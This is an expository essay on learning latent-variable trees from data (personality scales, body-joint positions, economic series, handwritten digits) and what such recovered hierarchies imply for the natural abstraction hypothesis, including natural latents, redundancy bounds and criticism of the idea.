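The low purity for the World Values Survey is partly due to how purity is calculated. The survey's published groups have about three items each, while the largest group the method found has eight, so that group's purity can't be much above 3/8.

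HEXACO is the most direct test of a hierarchy because its key has two levels, with 24 links between them that group 24 narrow facets into six broad domains. RLCD recovered parts of the lower level but little of the upper one. It found only five edges among the 25 hidden variables it inferred, and it left 176 of the 240 items without a hidden parent.

Zhang and colleagues also concealed between 20% and 90% of the item names and had a language model name each hidden variable using the learned graph. They scored each answer against the published name, which is a fairer test than asking whether a label looks sensible, because the right answer was fixed in advance. Their method was about 1.5 times as accurate as the strongest alternative with 20% of the names concealed, and about 1.9 times as accurate with 75% concealed. But a language model already contains a good deal of information about psychological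 scales, so a correct name doesn't come from the graph alone.

### Data that needed no hidden variables

The tree best supported by real data sometimes has no hidden variables. Wang and Li (2013), in *Beyond Physical Connections*, used latent trees to locate body parts in photographs. Their main dataset had 2,000 images of people playing sports, half for training and half for testing. Chow–Liu grouping on the positions of 14 joints added no hidden variables, and it still added none when they included ten larger parts, such as limbs.

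The algorithm learned a tree over the joints that resembled the human skeleton, without having the skeleton as input. This is one of the few cases where readers can compare a learned tree with a real structure, although Wang and Li did not measure the resemblance.

Wang and Li's full system located 62.8% of body parts correctly, compared with 58.9% for an earlier system by Yang and Ramanan that also used a tree. When both systems learned from a different set of photographs, the scores were 65.3% and 60.0%. The tree may not be responsible for the improvement, because Wang and Li also changed how the system recognizes each part. Most of the gain in the main test came from the legs, and the scores for the head, torso and upper arms were slightly lower than the earlier system's.

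A more relevant comparison is with a rival system that did use hidden variables. When both learned from only the first 200 training images, Wang and Li's system scored 59.0% and the rival 58.8%, so good performance on this task did not require hidden variables. Joints are visible and closely tied to their neighbours, so adding a hidden variable between two of them may explain little more.

### Economic series and images

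*Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (September 2026) tests its method on 14 monthly series from a database of the American economy. The researchers first used economic knowledge to sort the series into four groups: interest rates, credit, exchange rates, and share prices with volatility. They report that the factors their method found correspond well to these groups. In the learned graph, interest rates are connected to credit and exchange rates, which are both connected to share prices.

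The paper gives no score for this result and no comparison with another method, so the only support is that the graph looks economically sensible. Some of that agreement also comes from how the series are calculated. One interest-rate series is the ten-year yield minus the three-month rate, and both of those are in the same group. Two of the three credit series are spreads, calculated by subtracting the ten-year yield or the federal funds rate. Such series would be related even if no hidden factor connected credit with interest rates. They also violate the method's assumption that each measurement has independent noise.

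Images pose the opposite difficulty because they have thousands of measurements and no expected graph. Prashant and colleagues trained their network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and obtained a graph with 62 hidden variables. To interpret a variable, they changed its value and looked at how the generated image changed. Variables in the top layer typically affected which digit appeared, those in the middle layer how it was written, and those in the lowest layer small details.

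These descriptions also depend on judgment. The researchers started the network with three layers, so the number of levels was largely their choice. A variable several steps above the pixels will tend to affect more of the image than one just above them, whether or not it represents a more general concept.

Prashant and colleagues therefore added an indirect test that could be scored. The training images showed zeros and ones, coloured so that 90% of red digits were zeros and 90% of green digits were ones. In the test images, this relation was reversed. A simple classifier that relied on colour would be right only 10% of the time, while one that relied on shape could be right every time. Using the hidden variables their method learned, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 84.3% using those of a β-VAE, a common kind of network without a learned graph.

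In a second test, all the digits were blue. The method scored 75.3%, below the 76.6% of Graph VAE, an earlier network that also learns connections among its hidden variables. Each figure averages only three runs, and the standard deviations were 11 and 17 percentage points, so neither was clearly better. The two tests suggest the network separates shape from colour fairly well. They don't test whether its 62 variables are arranged correctly, and Graph VAE did about as well on blue digits without any guarantee of finding the right graph.

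### Finding the same hierarchy again

If a hidden variable is a feature of the world rather than of one analysis, other methods should find it too. Four methods applied to the same 216 months of share prices, however, found 12, 26, 29 and 45 hidden variables. Some of the difference comes from their rules for merging nodes, but an analyst counting the industries behind the prices would get a different answer from each method.

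The newsgroup results also depend on the method. Chow–Liu grouping with recursive grouping found 51 hidden variables from both half the posts and the full set, and its regularized version found 27 and 26, respectively. Recursive grouping alone found 8 from half the posts and 30 from all of them. Even in the star, the simplest model, the number of clusters (hidden states) grew from 10 to 16.

Two trees with 51 hidden variables can group the words quite differently, so a stable count doesn't mean the same variables returned. One could check this directly by learning a tree from each half of the posts and counting the splits the two trees share. Biologists routinely do something similar by resampling the positions in a DNA alignment and recording how often each branch reappears. Choi and colleagues reported counts and scores for the newsgroup trees, but not how many branches the trees shared.

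Differences between runs can also come from the fitting procedure. Mourad and colleagues found no simple rule for how many random starting points EM needs, and in some of their experiments EM failed to converge even with a very large number. If a topic disappears in a second run, it may have been absent from the data, or the algorithm may have stopped too early to find it.

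## What a recovered hierarchy says about natural abstractions

A hidden variable that reappeared in each half of a dataset would be a stable feature of that data under one method. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis makes a broader claim. As *Natural Abstractions* (2023) explains, it holds that complicated systems have small summaries and that many different learners come to use the same ones. A mouse running from a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction but not its individual hairs, because noise wipes out their effects before they reach the mouse. An animal with quite different aims could ignore the hairs too.

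*Natural Abstractions* separates this claim about learners from the mathematical claim that the shared abstractions are functions of information found in many parts of a system. The evidence about learners is mixed. Different image networks often develop similar internal circuits, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks trained on group composition, a task from algebra, learned different representations even with the same architecture and data order. Latent trees are more relevant to the mathematical claim.

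### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give that claim a precise form. They divide the observations into parts $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and call a variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. Mediation: the parts are independent given $\Lambda$.
2. Redundancy: each part alone determines $\Lambda$. In the approximate version, $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon$ for every $i$.

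$H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_i$. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the motion of molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about the motion of molecules in a distant chunk.

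Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each explains the dependence between them with a hidden variable that mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when Alice's is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use $X_1$ itself as the hidden variable, or $X_2$, since either one trivially mediates. It is sufficient because $X_1$ and $X_2$ share information only through Bob's variable, so anything that both of them determine must be contained in it. If Bob's variable misses mediation by $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and each part leaves at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then

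$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}}\mid\Lambda_{\text{Bob}})\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

A natural latent need not exist. An exact one requires functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ always holds, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given this shared value. In a latent tree with noise on every edge, every combination of leaf values is usually possible, so only constant functions satisfy the equation. The hidden variables in such a tree can therefore only be approximate natural latents.

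### The conjecture that abstractions nest

The translation theorem does not cover levels, but researchers use examples with levels to explain the hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* extends one of Wentworth's examples, in which one can describe a running computer by its electrons, by the voltages on its chips, or as an idealized logical circuit. Each description leaves out most of the detail in the one before.

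*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) proposes taking every subset of the observed variables and finding the information that all its members share and no other variable has. Each piece of information becomes a separate factor, and a factor shared by a larger set sits above those shared by its subsets. In a toy shop, for instance, "product" would be above "toy", which would be above "toy car" and "construction toy", and a LEGO car would belong under both of these.

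The result is a latent hierarchy that need not be a tree. Its layers need not be uniform either, since some parts of the world may have more levels than others. Prashant and colleagues' layering condition requires each hidden variable to be the same distance from all the observed variables below it, which would exclude many such hierarchies.

In the proposal, each factor is a natural latent for the variables directly below it, but only after conditioning on all their other ancestors. The argument also assumes that approximately deterministic functions can extract the shared information, and its author describes the result as a skeleton with major pieces missing. The claim that abstractions nest is therefore still a conjecture.

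A theory by Sam Eisenstat has stronger mathematical support. *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and the clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting differential equations in a notebook with both tags keeps the pile of notebooks small. The notebooks correspond to latent variables, and their tags to the observed variables those latent variables affect. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal ways of organizing the same information approximately correspond to each other.

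This result suits latent hierarchies better than a theorem about a single latent, because tags can overlap in any way. But it applies only if a nearly optimal organization exists, and some distributions have none. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat described the correspondences between neural networks and human concepts as empirical observations so far, which this kind of model is meant to explain.

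### Mediation without redundancy

In an exact latent tree, the branches at a hidden node are independent given that node, so the node mediates between them. Redundancy is an additional requirement, and concerns how much one part of a single record reveals about the hidden variable in that record. Tree-learning algorithms don't test it. They need only enough correlation to locate the node. A large sample can make up for weak correlations in locating the node, but it doesn't change how much each part of a record reveals.

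The following calculation is not from Wentworth and Lorell's paper. Suppose a hidden variable is a fair coin and each leaf attached to it matches it 90% of the time, which is an edge correlation of 0.8. One leaf leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the hidden variable. If each part is instead a group of leaves that takes a majority vote, the uncertainty falls quickly:

| Leaves in each group | Vote is wrong | Uncertainty left by the vote (bits) | Translation bound (bits) |
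|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.469 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 0.184 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 0.071 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.010 | 0.02 |

The last column gives the most uncertainty about the hidden variable that could remain once any other exact mediator between two such groups is known. With single leaves, the bound is nearly the whole bit, so it guarantees almost nothing. With nine leaves per group, any other mediator must determine the variable almost completely. The size of the majority also carries information, so nine leaves actually leave about 0.005 bits of uncertainty. An algorithm could learn the same star in both cases. Wentworth and Lorell also recommend grouping observations into a few large parts, because their error bound grows with the number of parts. For example, they treat a thousand rolls of a biased die as two parts of 500.

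Redundancy is harder to achieve higher in a tree. A general topic whose neighbours are all hidden is connected to each branch by one edge. If that edge preserves the state 90% of the time, the branch leaves at least 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the topic, even if it contains a million words. A single branch could reduce the uncertainty to 0.01 bits only if the edge correlation were about 0.998. Choi and colleagues merged a hidden variable with its neighbour when their correlation reached 0.9, so their procedure would have removed the topic.

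The alternative is many branches. Suppose a general topic has 18 subtopics, each with nine words, and every edge preserves the state 90% of the time. We split the subtopics into two groups of nine. If we estimate each subtopic by a majority vote of its words, and then the topic by a majority vote of the subtopics, either group leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the topic. A wide hierarchy can therefore have natural latents at several levels even when its edges are fairly noisy.

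In a deep binary tree, the root can mediate perfectly between the two halves of the tree and still be almost impossible to infer. Suppose a tree has 20 levels and a 20% chance of a flip on each edge, which is above the reconstruction threshold of about 14.6%. Its leaves, just over a million of them, together contain at most about 0.001 bits of information about the root. Seeing only the leaves in one half would still leave more than 0.999 of the original one bit of uncertainty. With enough samples, an algorithm could still recover the shape of the tree, including the root's position if the root had a third neighbour. But no one could tell the root's state from a single record, so the root would be of little use as a concept.

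The hardware topic in Zhang and Poon's text model is between these extremes. Before one reads a document, the uncertainty about whether it is in the hardware state is 0.529 bits. Checking whether "card" appears reduces this to 0.372 bits, and also checking for "video" and "driver" reduces it to 0.305 bits. More than half of the uncertainty remains, mainly because most documents contain none of the three words. The topic is therefore not close to a natural latent over those words, though the model may still describe the correlations well.

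Gaussian trees raise another difficulty because their hidden variables are continuous. Such a variable has infinitely many possible values, and noisy leaves never determine it exactly, so its entropy in bits, conditional on the leaves, is infinite. Rounding it to a few values, such as high and low, avoids this, but the rounded variable no longer accounts for all the dependence between the branches. Coarser rounding makes redundancy easier to satisfy but worsens mediation.

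### What the tree methods can contribute

The uniqueness of minimal latent trees is a reason to use these methods. Two analysts who assume a tree with the same number of states for every variable, and who have unlimited data from such a tree, must find the same hidden variables. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of convergence, but here it holds only between learners who share those assumptions.

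Redundancy would extend the agreement to learners whose models have different graphs or numbers of states. For example, Bob might use a star with a single four-state hidden variable that combines $h$ and $g$, which reproduces the leaf distribution of the four-leaf binary tree exactly. Tree uniqueness doesn't cover Bob's model because the number of states differs, but the translation theorem does, since it makes no assumption about states or graphs. If $h$ were redundant across two groups of leaves, it would be recoverable from any mediator between those groups, whatever model Bob used.

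Researchers could check this after fitting a tree by inferring each hidden variable from two separate groups of leaves in held-out records and counting how often the two answers agree. In the example above, votes from two groups of nine leaves should agree 99.8% of the time, and two single leaves only 82%. Researchers could also fit two different models to the same data and measure how well the hidden variables of one predict those of the other. For the share prices, this would be more informative than comparing how many hidden variables each method found, since a few broad variables might be functions of many narrow ones.

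Rank methods test something close to Wentworth's idea of abstraction. In the slides for *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth uses the singular values of covariances to check whether a few numbers summarize the information that is relevant far away. One list begins 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so a single direction accounts for nearly all of the covariance. A rank test likewise counts the directions that connect two groups of variables. It measures how many numbers mediate between the groups, but not how precisely either group determines those numbers.

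### Where the inference is weak

The number of hidden variables depends partly on how many states each may have. Suppose documents are about computers, sport or neither. Each computer word depends only on whether the document is about computers, and each sports word only on whether it is about sport. One three-state variable then gives exactly the same distribution as two connected binary variables. An analyst who allows only two states will find two concepts, and one who allows three can find one. This matters a great deal when counting concepts or levels, but it is less of a problem for natural latents, because the theory treats variables that determine each other as the same.

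The nesting in a learned tree is even weaker evidence. An algorithm that can return only trees will return one even if the world isn't arranged that way, and because the tree has no direction, the analyst chooses which end is the top. A hierarchy would support the conjecture that abstractions nest only if it predicted new data better than flexible models that have no hierarchy. The failure of a tree wouldn't refute the conjecture either, since the hierarchies in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* allow several parents.

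When a tree fits only approximately, the conclusion is weaker by an amount that can be partly measured. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ from one that factorizes along a graph also satisfies that factorization to within $\varepsilon$. So if a tree fits the observed data to within $\varepsilon$ bits per record, hidden values drawn from the fitted tree mediate between the observed variables to within $\varepsilon$. However, $\varepsilon$ is hard to find. The best newsgroup tree would need about 20.6 bits to encode a typical test post, but no one knows how many the true distribution would need. If the difference were even one bit, the bound would guarantee nothing about a binary hidden variable, which has at most one bit of information.

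The choice of observed variables is the most serious problem, because it can create redundancy. Adding eight near-synonyms of "card" to the word list would make the hardware topic much easier to infer without changing what people write about. Psychologists do this deliberately when they write several questions about one trait. An algorithm that recovers the trait may have found a feature of people or only the design of the questionnaire. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the observations into parts. *Condensation* acknowledges that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

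Critics see this dependence on the observer as a reason to reject the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural* takes this position, and covers much of the same ground as an earlier essay arguing that natural abstractions are observer-dependent. Proponents accept that different observers will have different concepts. As *Natural Abstractions* describes their view, a person who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would learn it from a few examples. Learners would thus have different subsets of the same set of abstractions.

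That reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a concept missing from one tree no longer counts against it. The view also holds that the shared set of concepts is roughly discrete, which is easier to test. For example, one can estimate both the speed and the temperature of a spinning gear from many of its parts, and therefore any weighted sum of the two. Proponents predict that learners will use speed and temperature but not arbitrary mixtures. Redundancy can't explain this preference, because the mixtures are just as redundant, and a natural latent containing both quantities is unique only up to invertible transformations. The methods for nonlinear hierarchies leave the same ambiguity when a hidden node has several components.

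Learners can also converge on hidden variables that aren't natural latents. In the small artificial language described earlier, the first pair of tokens determines its hidden parent exactly, but the second pair only reduces the uncertainty about that parent from 1.58 bits to one. The parent mediates between the two pairs but isn't redundant across them. Yet in larger languages of this kind, convolutional networks and transformers both learned to represent the hidden symbols, because these were the most compact way to predict the rest of the string. A guarantee that covers every possible mediator, including wasteful ones such as a copy of the second pair, requires redundancy, but learners under pressure to find compact representations may converge without it.
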